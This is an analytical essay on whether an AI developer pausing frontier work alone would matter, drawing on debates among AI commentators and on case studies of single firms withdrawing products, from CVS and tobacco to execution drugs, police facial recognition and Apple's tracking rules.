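The debate about a unilateral pause is mainly about catastrophe, not jobs, but it also depends on what rivals do. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* said it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic argued that a meaningful pause would have to include "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier", as quoted by the legal news site Lawfare, and that each would need a credible way to show it had slowed. A company that paused alone would achieve much less, because less cautious developers would continue. The day before Anthropic's paper was published, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

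Some evidence supports this pessimism. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Lawfare explains that no lab could be confident the others would follow, and that each may believe it is more careful than its competitors. But the letter was an appeal from outsiders, and nobody has yet seen how labs would respond if the leading developer stopped.

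Some critics doubt that Anthropic sincerely wants to slow down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that the June post was not a genuine call to do so and that Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, would never slow down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, although that did not commit him to anything. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and questions whether the industry should police itself. A company's motives may explain why it proposes a joint pause instead of stopping alone, but they don't determine whether stopping alone would work.

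In autumn 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known case against a company stopping alone. He coined the name SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") for the view that safety-minded companies must stop whatever their rivals do. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his argument. Alexander argues that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. The world may then depend on the most careful companies having a lead, so that they can use it to work on safety just before AI becomes dangerous. A company that stops now gives up that lead. In a later reply, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second.

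Decker (2026) adds an economic reason in *Three Points About AI Safety*. Delays and extra monitoring are expensive, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. If the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The automation company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent.

By the bound above, a leader with a two-month lead can delay the frontier by two months even if nobody follows, but only once. Alexander wants to save those months for the end. felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that nobody knows when the critical period will come, and that a pause that ends before it may gain no time during it, or even lose some. This favours limits that a company or government can tighten gradually, rather than a complete stop.

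Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. His *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) proposes a conditional pause in which one lab stops its frontier training, and perhaps its smaller-scale capabilities research, and resumes if the others don't follow. The company can define the pause to fit its teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. If nobody joins, it loses some of its lead but can still compete. If others do join, the delay can be much longer than the lead. The company has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals are really following, a difficulty Irving acknowledges. A rival could announce a pause and secretly keep training, or wait to see whether the first company gives up.

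Others object to the reasoning behind staying in the race. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that a plan to stay ahead because "we are the good guys" has almost the same practical effect as an openly domineering plan to win. He borrows a test from Alexander's own older essays, which is whether the world would be better if everyone acted this way. Every lab can believe it is the careful one, so the rule permits all of them to speed up. Häggström goes further, arguing that a company on track to destroy the world must unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so. He faults Amodei for recommending a 60- to 90-day wait but adopting only 14 days unilaterally.

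Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause may well fail, and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but expects that stopping and speaking out in reasonable ways would still help. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Under this plan, if the talks fail and China is set on racing, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

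These disagreements come from different estimates of how likely rivals are to follow, and no one has good evidence on that. Suppose a leader two months ahead starts a conditional pause and gives up after two months if nobody joins. If there is a 10 percent chance that all its serious rivals join for a year, the expected delay is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 months, compared with 2 months if nobody would join. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 percent would expect a delay barely longer than 2 months, and would have a reason to save the lead for later.

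A pause in research would at first affect automation less than either side's language suggests, because the developer would keep selling its existing models and businesses are still learning to use them. In Irving's version, the developer would also move research staff to alignment and products. Better products could make the current models easier to adopt, so such a pause might increase automation in the short run, even as it held back models that would have automated more later.

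## Unilateral withdrawals in other industries

No leading AI developer has yet stopped alone for long enough to show how rivals and customers would respond. Companies in other industries have withdrawn products on principle while competitors kept selling them, and three of these cases left some record of what customers did next. The American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in 2014. From 2011, drug makers refused to supply drugs for executions in the United States. In 2019 and 2020, several technology companies declined to sell facial recognition to police.

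### CVS and tobacco

CVS stopped selling tobacco at its more than 7,800 shops on September 3, 2014, giving up about $2 billion in annual sales. The company estimated that it had held 1.5 to 2 percent of the US tobacco market, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Its customers could still buy tobacco nearby. In a 2012 survey cited in WUSF's *Most Smokers Don't Buy Their Cigarettes At CVS* (2014), 63.4 percent of people bought their cigarettes at convenience stores and only 3.6 percent at drugstores.

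*Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*, by Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017), is the main study of the results. The researchers used a national panel of households that scan everything they buy, wherever they buy it. Of the 8,952 households that bought cigarettes in the three months before CVS stopped selling tobacco, 185 bought them only at CVS, 453 at CVS and elsewhere, and 8,314 only at other shops. The researchers followed the households for a year and counted a household as having stopped if it bought no cigarettes for six months.

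| Where the household had bought cigarettes | Stopped buying | Likelihood of stopping, adjusted (other shops only = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Only at CVS | 31% | 1.38 |
| At CVS and elsewhere | 11% | 0.82 (not significant) |
| Only at other shops | 19% | 1 |

The adjustment matters because households that bought only at CVS were light buyers. Half of them had bought four packs or fewer in three months, and a household that rarely buys cigarettes can easily go six months without buying any. Before the adjustment for this and other differences, they were 2.4 times as likely to stop. The adjusted figure of 38 percent has a margin of error from 6 to 81 percent.

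By a rough calculation from the adjusted figure, about 24 of every 100 CVS-only households would have stopped buying cigarettes anyway. CVS's decision led another 7 or so to stop, and the other 69 bought cigarettes elsewhere. So roughly nine in ten of the households that would have kept buying without the decision still did. The effect was larger, perhaps one in five, among households that had bought at least three packs in the three months, but there were only 88 of them.

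CVS-only households bought about a quarter of the packs that CVS sold to the panel. Households that already used other shops bought the rest, and they were no more likely to stop buying cigarettes than people who had never bought them at CVS. These multi-shop households are like businesses that already pay two AI developers.

### Did total cigarette sales fall?

To estimate the effect on total sales, Polinski and colleagues compared 13 states where CVS had at least 15 percent of the market with the only three states in their data that had no CVS pharmacies: Colorado, Oregon and Washington. They used sales records from drugstores, supermarkets, convenience stores and petrol stations for 32 months before the change and eight months after it. They report that smokers in the 13 states bought 95 million fewer packs over those eight months, a fall of 1 percent, or about five packs per smoker.

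That total leaves out part of the result. The statistical model allows sales to jump at the moment of the change and then follow a new trend. The trend was downward, with the decline growing by 0.14 packs per smoker each month, but the model also estimated an immediate rise of 0.52 packs per smoker per month. The researchers excluded the rise from their total because it was not statistically significant, meaning the data could not rule out zero. Excluding itamounts to assuming the rise was zero, however, which is no better an estimate. Including it cancels about 4.2 of the 5.3 packs and leaves a fall of about 0.2 percent, too small to distinguish from no change.

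Another weakness is that there were only three comparison states. Legal cannabis shops opened in two of them, Colorado and Washington, in 2014, which might also have affected tobacco sales.

These figures give a rough value for the diverted share, d. If CVS had 2 percent of cigarette sales and the total fell by 1 percent, half of its sales disappeared and d was 0.5. If the total fell by 0.2 percent, d was 0.9. CVS's share was probably above 2 percent in states where it had many shops, which would make d higher. The household data also suggest that d was near the upper end of this range. Even if a fifth of the packs bought by CVS-only households disappeared, that would be about 5 percent of CVS's cigarette sales. For the total to fall by 1 percent, many other people would have to have smoked less without stopping, perhaps because they made fewer impulse purchases or saw the anti-smoking campaign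 that CVS was running at the time.

CVS had a stake in the study's result. It paid for the study, bought the data and took part in the design, analysis and approval of the article, and all six researchers worked for the company at the time. It had already announced the 1 percent figure in September 2015, when Fortune (2015) described the release as an attempt to prove that the ban was more than corporate strategy. A peer-reviewed journal published the full study, and the researchers reported the unfavourable estimate in enough detail for a reader to redo the calculation, but they chose which estimates went into the headline figure.

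Researchers without ties to CVS found smaller or narrower effects. Phillips, Ahern and colleagues (2022), in *Cigarettes smoked among daily and non-daily smokers following CVS Health’s tobacco-free pharmacy*, used a government survey of 13,814 smokers in metropolitan areas, some interviewed just before the change and others four or eight months after it. They found no effect among daily smokers. Consumption did fall among people who smoked only on some days and lived where CVS had the largest share of pharmacies, compared with similar smokers in areas without CVS. The estimated drop was about 0.4 cigarettes per day of smoking.

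As a check, Phillips and colleagues repeated the analysis with Rite Aid, a chain that kept selling tobacco, and found no similar effect. But they had only one survey from before the change, so they couldn't test whether smoking had already been falling faster in areas with many CVS shops. The effect on total consumption must also be small, because occasional smokers smoked at most 8 percent of the cigarettes. They made up 22 percent of the sample and averaged four cigarettes on the days they smoked, while daily smokers averaged 14 a day.

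*Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior* (Ali, Neff and colleagues, 2020) found that attempts to quit rose by 2.2 percent in counties with many CVS shops, compared with counties that had none, but the proportion of smokers who smoked every day did not change. Pradeep Chintagunta and Ali Goli studied several markets where pharmacies had dropped tobacco and found little evidence that smokers changed their overall behaviour (summarised in Chicago Booth Review's *Should Drug Stores Be in the Tobacco Business?*).

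Customers' responses are consistent with the idea that people work hardest to replace what they value most. People who wanted a cigarette every day went to another shop, while some who used to buy cigarettes on impulse when paying for something else went without.

### What the tobacco ban cost, and who followed

CVS lost more than its tobacco sales when it stopped selling tobacco, because some smokers took the rest of their shopping elsewhere. Chintagunta and Goli estimate that a pharmacy's sales of other products fall by about 4 percent when it stops selling tobacco, whether by choice or by law, according to INFORMS's *Banning Unhealthy Products in Plea for Public Health Has Financial Downfalls* (2021). They also found that more non-smoking households came to the shops, but not enough to offset the loss in the short run. CVS could afford the loss because its revenue was about $139 billion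 in 2014, much of it from managing prescription benefits for employers and insurers.

In 2017, CVS was still the only one of the five largest pharmacy chains that sold no tobacco (Ali, Neff and colleagues, 2018, *The Impact of the CVS Removal of Tobacco Products on Cigarette Consumption*). CVS has kept this policy. In January 2026, none of its 1,067 California pharmacies had a tobacco licence, while 358 of the 489 Walgreens pharmacies there did (Gordon, Corelli and colleagues, 2026, *Ending the Sale of Tobacco in California Pharmacies*). Walgreens stopped selling e-cigarettes in 2019 but decided to resume after a private equity firm bought the company.

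Laws did more than imitation by competitors to end tobacco sales in pharmacies. Massachusetts banned these sales in 2018, New York in 2020 and Maine in 2025. Gordon and colleagues, who favour a similar law in California, count more than 250 American municipalities with such a rule. CVS's withdrawal can't explain all of these laws, since San Francisco passed the first ban in 2008, six years before CVS stopped selling tobacco. The chain Target had already stopped selling cigarettes in 1996. CVS may have made later laws easier to pass by showing that a large chain could survive without tobacco, but none of these studies tests that.

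### The drug makers' refusals

In 2010, nearly every American execution was by lethal injection, and most states used the anaesthetic sodium thiopental as the first drug. Hospira was the only company that made it for the US market, so a prison that could no longer buy it from Hospira had no other approved source. CVS's customers, by contrast, could buy the same cigarettes at other stores.

Hospira had production problems and planned to make the anesthetic sodium thiopental in Italy, where the authorities demanded a guarantee that none would be used in executions. The company couldn't give one, so it left the market in January 2011, and American hospitals lost the drug too. States turned to pentobarbital, a sedative whose only licensed US supplier was the Danish company Lundbeck, and other refusals followed.

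| Date | Company | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| January 2011 | Hospira | Stops making sodium thiopental |
| July 2011 | Lundbeck | Bars sales of pentobarbital to prisons in states that carry out executions |
| 2012 | Fresenius Kabi | Bars sales of the anaesthetic propofol for executions |
| 2015 | Akorn | Stops selling the sedative midazolam and the painkiller hydromorphone to prisons |
| May 2016 | Pfizer | Restricts seven drugs after taking over Hospira |

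By the time Pfizer acted, more than 20 American and European manufacturers had similar rules, and states could no longer buy a federally approved drug for executions on the open market. The refusals were only partly voluntary. Britain restricted exports of sodium thiopental to the United States in late 2010, after a small London wholesaler had supplied several states. A year later the European Union required a licence to export sedatives that prisons could use in executions. Campaigners also publicised the names of companies whose products were used in executions.

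Refusing to supply prisons cost the manufacturers almost nothing, because a prison needs only a few vials, compared with thousands for a hospital system. Controlling resale was harder. Lundbeck replaced ordinary wholesalers with a single distributor and made buyers promise in writing not to pass the drug on. Such controls sometimes failed. In 2017 the distributor McKesson sued Arkansas, saying that the state's prison department had bought a paralysing drug without disclosing that it was for executions, and the state executed four men that April.

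### How states replaced the drugs

States found substitutes in three ways. They first tried other drugs. Florida began using midazolam in 2013 and other states followed, but some of the executions went badly wrong. In Arizona in 2014, Joseph Wood took nearly two hours to die. The Supreme Court allowed midazolam the next year. Florida later moved to etomidate, an anaesthetic that several generic manufacturers sell, over the objections of the company that had developed it.

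The second method was to buy from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order from raw ingredients and do not need the manufacturer's product. Texas did this from 2013 and kept up nearly the same pace, with 15 executions in 2012 and 16 in 2013. These pharmacies also feared publicity, so more than a dozen states passed laws that keep suppliers' names secret. The secrecy mattered a lot in South Carolina, which had carried out no executions since May 2011, partly because it could not buy drugs. It passed its secrecy law in May 2023 and had pentobarbital by September, after more than 1,300 inquiries to possible suppliers.

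States could also switch to execution methods that don't use drugs. Alabama used nitrogen gas for the first time in January 2024. In 2025, South Carolina became the first state in 15 years to use a firing squad (The Intercept, 2025). Idaho passed a law making the firing squad its main method from July 2026. No drug maker's refusal can affect these methods, although companies that make nitrogen have also started to refuse sales for executions.

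Some substitutes were probably crueller than the original. The Death Penalty Information Center (2025), which tracks executions and criticises how states carry them out, describes a nitrogen execution in Alabama that took nearly 40 minutes. An autopsy on a man executed by firing squad in South Carolina found that the bullets had missed his heart. The Intercept reports that Byron Black groaned and cried out during his execution by pentobarbital in Tennessee, and that an autopsy found fluid in his lungs. A developer that withholds a carefully made product runs a similar risk if its customers turn to a less carefully made one.

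### Did the refusals reduce executions?

The United States carried out 46 executions in 2010, 28 in 2015 and 11 in 2021. The timing fits a shortage of lethal injection drugs, but executions had already fallen from 98 in 1999, when the drugs were plentiful. Juries were imposing far fewer death sentences, and the pandemic delayed executions in 2020 and 2021. There were still only 26 new death sentences in 2024, according to JURIST's *1,600th modern US execution carried out as death row population continues decline* (2024).

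Individual states offer better evidence than the national total. Ohio has executed nobody since July 2018, and its governor, Mike DeWine, has repeatedly postponed executions because of trouble obtaining the drugs. DeWine was concerned that if officials used any manufacturer's medicines in executions, manufacturers might stop selling the state medicines for its other patients. That threat gave the companies more power than control over a single drug would have. JURIST notes that Utah, South Carolina and Indiana all resumed executions in 2024 after more than a decade. South Carolina and Indiana did so once they had obtained pentobarbital.

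Other pauses in executions had several causes. Law360's *Executions Rose In 2024 As Death Penalty Support Wanes* connects governors' moratoriums in six states with problems with execution methods, especially the supply of drugs. But the governors of California, Oregon and Pennsylvania objected to the death penalty itself or to courts applying it unfairly, so more drugs would not have restarted executions there. Tennessee stopped in 2022 because it had not tested its drugs properly, and it resumed in 2025 with pentobarbital.

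Executions then rose from 25 in 2024 to 48 in 2025, including two still scheduled for that week, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *The Numbers Are In* (2025). Florida accounted for most of the increase. Michigan Public's *Executions nearly double in 2025 due to dramatic rise in Florida* (2025) reports that the state executed more people than in any previous year. Florida already had a working protocol in 2024, when it executed one person, so the rise reflects a political decision to use it more often. The earlier shortage had not reduced the state's ability to carry out executions once its governor wanted them.

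The refusals therefore delayed executions by years in some states and hardly at all in others. Nobody has produced a reliable national estimate, because that would require knowing how many executions courts and governors would have allowed if drugs had been easy to buy. The delay mattered a great deal to prisoners in South Carolina, some of whom won appeals or died of natural causes during the 13 years without executions. A temporary delay can permanently affect the people it covers, even if the earlier policy eventually resumes.

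### Facial recognition and the police

The technology companies had much less control over their market. On June 8, 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM announced it would no longer sell general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon suspended police use of its image-analysis service, Rekognition, for a year. The next day Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a federal law governed its use. Amazon made its suspension indefinite in May 2021.

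None of the three was a leading supplier to the police. Microsoft said it had no police customers before it withdrew. Amazon never published how many it had, and the best known was a sheriff's office in Oregon. Most departments that used facial recognition bought it from companies that kept selling it, either specialists such as NEC, Idemia and DataWorks Plus or Clearview AI, a start-up that had copied billions of photographs from the internet.

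Clearview said that more than 2,400 American police agencies used its service in 2020, and its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for them. These are the company's own figures, and official audits cover only the federal government. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 20 of the 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers had used facial recognition. Of the 14 that used other organisations' systems in criminal investigations, 13 did not track which systems their staff used. A second audit, in 2023, counted roughly 60,000 searches by federal investigators between 2019 and 2022, when their agencies did not require training.

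The audits show that police use continued after the three companies withdrew. They cannot establish whether the withdrawals slowed its growth, because there is no national count of searches before June 2020 and no comparison group.

The withdrawals also had exceptions. Amazon still allowed organisations that look for missing children and trafficking victims, such as Thorn and Marinus Analytics, to use Rekognition. The GAO's second audit lists services from both organisations among those that federal investigators used, so some investigators may have continued to rely on Amazon's software indirectly. The Justice Department's inventory of its AI projects later included an FBI plan to use Rekognition to search images for things such as weapons and nudity. Amazon maintained that this was consistent with its suspension, which covered comparing faces. In 2023, IBM won a British government contract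 for a system that lets police and immigration officers match faces. IBM argued that this system was not the general-purpose product it had given up.

Congress never passed the law that Microsoft was waiting for. Vermont restricted police use of facial recognition in 2020, and Maine did so in 2021. Virginia almost entirely banned local police from using it in 2021, then allowed it again, with conditions, a year later. As with tobacco, some places had acted before the companies did. San Francisco, for example, banned its own city agencies from using the technology in May 2019.

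### Axon's six-year pause

Axon, which makes the Taser, was in a stronger position because it was the largest supplier of police body cameras. Its ethics board of outside experts reported in June 2019 that facial recognition was not reliable or fair enough for these cameras. The board also refused to endorse any version that police forces could fully customise, according to Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras*. Axon accepted the recommendation. It did not yet offer the feature, so it had no sales to give up.

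Axon withheld a camera that recognises people as an officer walks past them, but police could still run recorded video through another company's software. Live recognition seems to have stayed mostly off police body cameras for several years. A small competitor, Wolfcom, offered police the feature in 2020, but Motorola Solutions, Axon's main rival, told the Associated Press that it had deliberately not done so, without ruling it out for the future. California banned facial recognition on police body cameras from 2020 and let the ban expire at the end of 2022. The technology also had problems with moving cameras and poor light, so nobody can tell how much of the delay was due to Axon.

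Axon has now partly reversed its decision. In December 2025, its founder announced that the company was resuming its evaluation of facial recognition and described the 2019 decision as "not yet" (Smith, 2025, *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*). Police in Edmonton, Canada, had just begun a trial with up to 50 officers for the rest of that month (Biometric Update, *Edmonton police first to test facial recognition body cams from Axon*). The cameras checked passers-by against a watch list of about 7,000 people (Daily Excelsior, *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested on Canadian city's*).

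Smith says the trial is consistent with putting "ethics before deployment". A former chair of the ethics board told the Associated Press that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or outside scrutiny. Biometric Update reports that Alberta's privacy commissioner found the police had started the trial without the required approval. It also quotes an article by Gideon Christian, a law professor, who objects that cameras meant to hold the police to account would now help them watch the public.

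Axon could have reversed the pause at any time. The digital-rights group EFF points out that the company had continued its research on face recognition after 2019. Most of the ethics board had also resigned in 2022 over Axon's plan to put Tasers on drones, so they were no longer there to defend the pause they had recommended. A dominant firm's restraint can hold back a whole market, but the market can change just as fast when the firm changes its mind. Axon already sells cameras and software to thousands of police forces, so it could introduce face recognition quickly if it decided to go further.

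### Conditions for a lasting effect

The table treats Axon separately from the other technology companies because its market position was so different.

| | CVS and tobacco | Execution drugs | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft | Axon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of supply | 1.5–2% of US tobacco sales | All approved US supply of thiopental, then of pentobarbital | Small among US police; no official figure | Largest maker of police body cameras |
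| Ease of substitution | Very easy | Hard at first; easier with secrecy laws and new methods | Easy, from specialist suppliers | Hard for live recognition, easy for recorded video |
| Duration | Since 2014 | Since 2011 | Since 2020, with exceptions | 2019 to the trial of December 2025 |
| Other firms | No other top-five pharmacy chain by 2017 | More than 20 manufacturers by 2016 | Specialist suppliers carried on | Main rival also held back |
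| Law | Bans in three states, though cities had acted first | Export controls in Europe; secrecy laws in US states that weakened the refusals | Limits in some states and cities, no federal law | Three-year ban in California |
| Measured effect | Sales down 1% by CVS's estimate, about 0.2% with the omitted term | Pauses of years in some states; no reliable national estimate | None measured | None measured; live recognition remained rare |

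How long a firm keeps its policy is a poor guide to how long the effect lasts. CVS has refused to sell cigarettes for 12 years, but within months its customers were probably buying nearly all of those cigarettes from other shops. South Carolina's executions stopped for 13 years because the state could not easily get the lethal injection drugs that manufacturers withheld.

The drug makers had the largest effect, and they had several advantages. They controlled an input that prisons could not quickly replace, their competitors also refused to supply it, and European governments supported them. Refusing lost them almost no revenue, so no manufacturer had much reason to keep supplying prisons. They could also identify the buyer they wanted to exclude, even if some vials got through. The effect weakened when determined buyers with the power to write laws found ways around the restrictions.

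An AI developer that refused to automate ordinary office work would have few of these advantages. It can have a far larger market share than CVS had, but its customers can often switch almost as easily as smokers could. It would be most like Hospira in the weeks or months when no rival can match its best model, because the retained effect, 1 − d, is highest then.

These cases cannot show which condition matters most. Nearly all the conditions were present in the drug case, so it is impossible to tell whether scarcity would have been enough without the other refusals or the export controls. The outcomes are also too different to compare, because cigarette sales, executions and photograph searches have no common unit. Only the tobacco case has studies with comparison groups, and their estimates of the effect on total sales range from a 1 percent fall to almost no change.

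The choice of cases may also bias the answer. All of them were famous, and companies that announce a withdrawal may be the ones most likely to stick to it or to influence lawmakers. If a small firm quietly dropped a product and competitors took over its customers within a week, probably nobody would have studied it. Adding Amazon's minimum wage or Apple's tracking rule would make single firms look more influential. For a fairer test, a researcher would have to list every withdrawal in several industries before looking at any results.

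## How one firm's choice spreads to rivals and into law

The drug makers' refusals had their largest effect once more than 20 manufacturers had similar rules. An AI developer's restraint would also have far more effect if rivals copied it. The imitation rate, m, measures how much they do. Rivals might copy it to attract staff or customers, because they depend on a platform the developer controls, or because a legislature requires it.

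### The Race to the Top

Amodei argues that competition can spread good practices as well as bad ones, and calls this the "Race to the Top". One company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and others adopt it to compete for staff, customers and good publicity. Amodei's main example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

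Amodei gives no figures and does not list practices that rivals ignored, and his argument makes Anthropic look good. But the argument is plausible where skilled staff are scarce and care about the practice in question. Many AI researchers care about catastrophic risks, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking for the means to slow development. There is no similar sign that researchers would turn down a job because the employer's products automate office work.

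Competition for customers has spread at least one practice quickly. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers of its AI assistants against copyright claims. Google made a similar promise in October, OpenAI in November and Anthropic in December. Customers gained from the promise, so a developer that did not match it risked losing sales. A limit on automation instead gives customers a reason to leave.

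### Amazon's $15 minimum wage

Economists have measured in detail how far one employer's pay policy spreads to others. In October 2018, Amazon announced a minimum wage of $15 an hour for all its American workers, about twice the federal minimum of $7.25. If other employers had to match it to keep their staff, Amazon's decision would have raised pay well beyond its own warehouses.

Early evidence suggested that when one large employer raises pay, others nearby do too. Derenoncourt, Noelke and colleagues (2021), in *Spillover Effects from Voluntary Employer Minimum Wages*, used millions of online job advertisements to study minimum wage increases at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Costco. They estimated that a 10 percent rise in Amazon's advertised pay led to a 2.3 percent rise at other employers in the same area. *The Effects of Major Retailers Raising Their Minimum Wages* (2021), a summary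 from the National Bureau of Economic Research, called the spillovers "striking".

The economists have since withdrawn the result, because it came from a statistical effect called mean reversion. Suppose an employer usually pays $13 an hour but posts only two advertisements in September, both for its worst-paid jobs at $11. In November it posts a more typical mix, and its average advertised wage returns to $13. Nobody got a raise, but the employer appears to have responded to Amazon. When the economists tested for this by pretending the announcements had come at other times, the evidence for spillovers disappeared.

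Derenoncourt and Weil (2024), in *Voluntary Minimum Wages*, repeated the research with payroll records of actual pay. Their data cover more than 18 million hourly workers and 20 minimum-wage increases at five large retailers. The $15 minimums raised average pay at the retailers that adopted them by about 10 percent. Pay at other local employers did not change over the next six months, even where the retailer employed a large share of local workers or where workers regularly moved between it and the other firms. The retailers are anonymous in the data, so there is no separate estimate for Amazon. The version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* (2025) describes the spillovers as small and often economically negligible.

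Other employers did not have to respond because they could still hire as many people as before. The retailers' workers stayed longer, so fewer looked for jobs elsewhere, but the retailers also needed fewer replacements. Derenoncourt and Weil contrast this with an earlier study of American veterans' hospitals. When those hospitals raised nurses' pay by 10 percent, neighbouring hospitals raised theirs by about 1.9 percent. Nurses and experienced AI researchers are both harder to replace than shop workers, so Amodei's argument about recruitment is more believable than the retail result alone would suggest.

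The study covers local competition, so it does not rule out imitation at the national level. Announcements by large retailers multiplied in 2021 and 2022, when workers were scarce, and Derenoncourt and Weil compare this to an arms race. But the retailers also had a common reason to act, because Fight for $15, a union-backed campaign, had been pressing companies and state governments since 2012. They could therefore have adopted the same policy within a few years without copying each other.

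Amazon also promised in 2018 to lobby for a higher federal minimum wage. Congress has not raised it since 2009.

### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple changed how other companies' apps track iPhone users without having to persuade those companies. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. If a user refuses, the operating system gives the app a row of zeros instead of the phone's advertising identifier, a number that advertisers use to recognise the same person in different apps.

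Facebook and other companies that depended on this identifier could get it only from Apple, and they could reach iPhone owners' phones only through Apple's operating system. Apple could also remove an app from its store for breaking the rules. Meta, Facebook's owner, estimated in early 2022 that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year, but it kept its apps on the iPhone. According to Frankfurt research cited by 9to5Mac, the share of American Apple users whom advertisers could track fell from about 73 to 18 percent.

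*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared older and newer versions of nearly 1,700 iPhone apps. On a phone that allowed tracking, 26 percent of the older versions sent the identifier over the internet. None of the newer versions did so on a phone set to refuse tracking. But the apps still contained, on average, between three and four tracking libraries, pieces of outside code that collect data about users. Nine apps broke Apple's rules by using software from a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba to work out a substitute identifier from other information about the phone. The researchers reported this to Apple in November 2021, and some of the apps were still doing it in February 2022.

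Apple could therefore enforce the part of its policy that depended on its own software, but it had trouble controlling what happened on other companies' servers. An AI developer faces the same limit when it requires human review inside a customer's systems.

Apple also had no control over Android, the rival system that Google owns. From late 2021, Google let Android users delete their advertising identifier, but it did not require apps to ask permission before using it. Google also developed a set of more private advertising tools called Privacy Sandbox. In October 2025, it announced that it would retire most of them, on Android and in its Chrome browser, partly because few companies had adopted them (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*).

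Competition authorities have since limited how Apple can use its power. In February 2025, Germany's Bundeskartellamt took the preliminary view that Apple might be favouring itself. Reuters' *Apple To Change App Data Consent Rules, German Regulator Says* (2026) reported in August 2026 that Apple had agreed to redesign the prompts, because its own apps asked for consent in more favourable terms than other companies' apps could. The commitments last seven years. ZAW (2026), a German advertising association that welcomed the finding, says the finding also gives companies harmed by the prompt grounds to claim damages.

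AI developers have a weaker version of Apple's power over the companies that build on their models. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its services to build competing products, and that Anthropic has cut off several companies. But a company that loses access to Claude can build its product on another developer's model and still reach the same customers. The makers of operating systems for computers and phones are in a position closer to Apple's. If Microsoft required every agent on Windows to get a person's approval before sending a payment, the rule would apply no matter who trained the model. It would also invite the German objection if Microsoft's own agent faced an easier test.

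### From a company policy to three state laws

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a large AI developer. These frameworks list the dangerous abilities a company will test its models for, such as help with biological weapons, and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. In a 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the other companies all followed "within a few months". OpenAI did, but Google and Meta took longer.

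| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its framework |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a first version of its own |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes one, and 16 companies promise to do so at a summit in Seoul |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes one |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 |
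| July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 |

Meta took 17 months to publish its framework, which appeared just before the deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul. Britain had asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the research group now called METR was promoting the same kind of policy. Without Anthropic, developers would probably still have published frameworks, perhaps some months later and in a different form.

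The three laws made part of this voluntary practice compulsory. Amodei supported SB 53, arguing that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress, although Anthropic would have preferred a national standard. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's law requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the news site The Paypers. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls this the first such requirement in any state.

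In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic helped to pass all three laws. Anthropic's example probably made them easier to pass, because the main developers already had most of the required documents and could hardly call the requirements unworkable. OpenAI had asked California's governor to let developers comply through federal or European arrangements instead. But the idea of regulating frameworks did not depend on Anthropic's support. In 2024, California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it.

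A law can bind companies that would never have copied the practice, and it can stop those that did from quietly dropping it. These laws place weaker limits on what the frameworks contain. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a framework and follow it, but can later weaken it by publishing the new version and the reasons for the change. Competition can push developers to do so. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports that Anthropic later loosened its own pledge to delay risky models.

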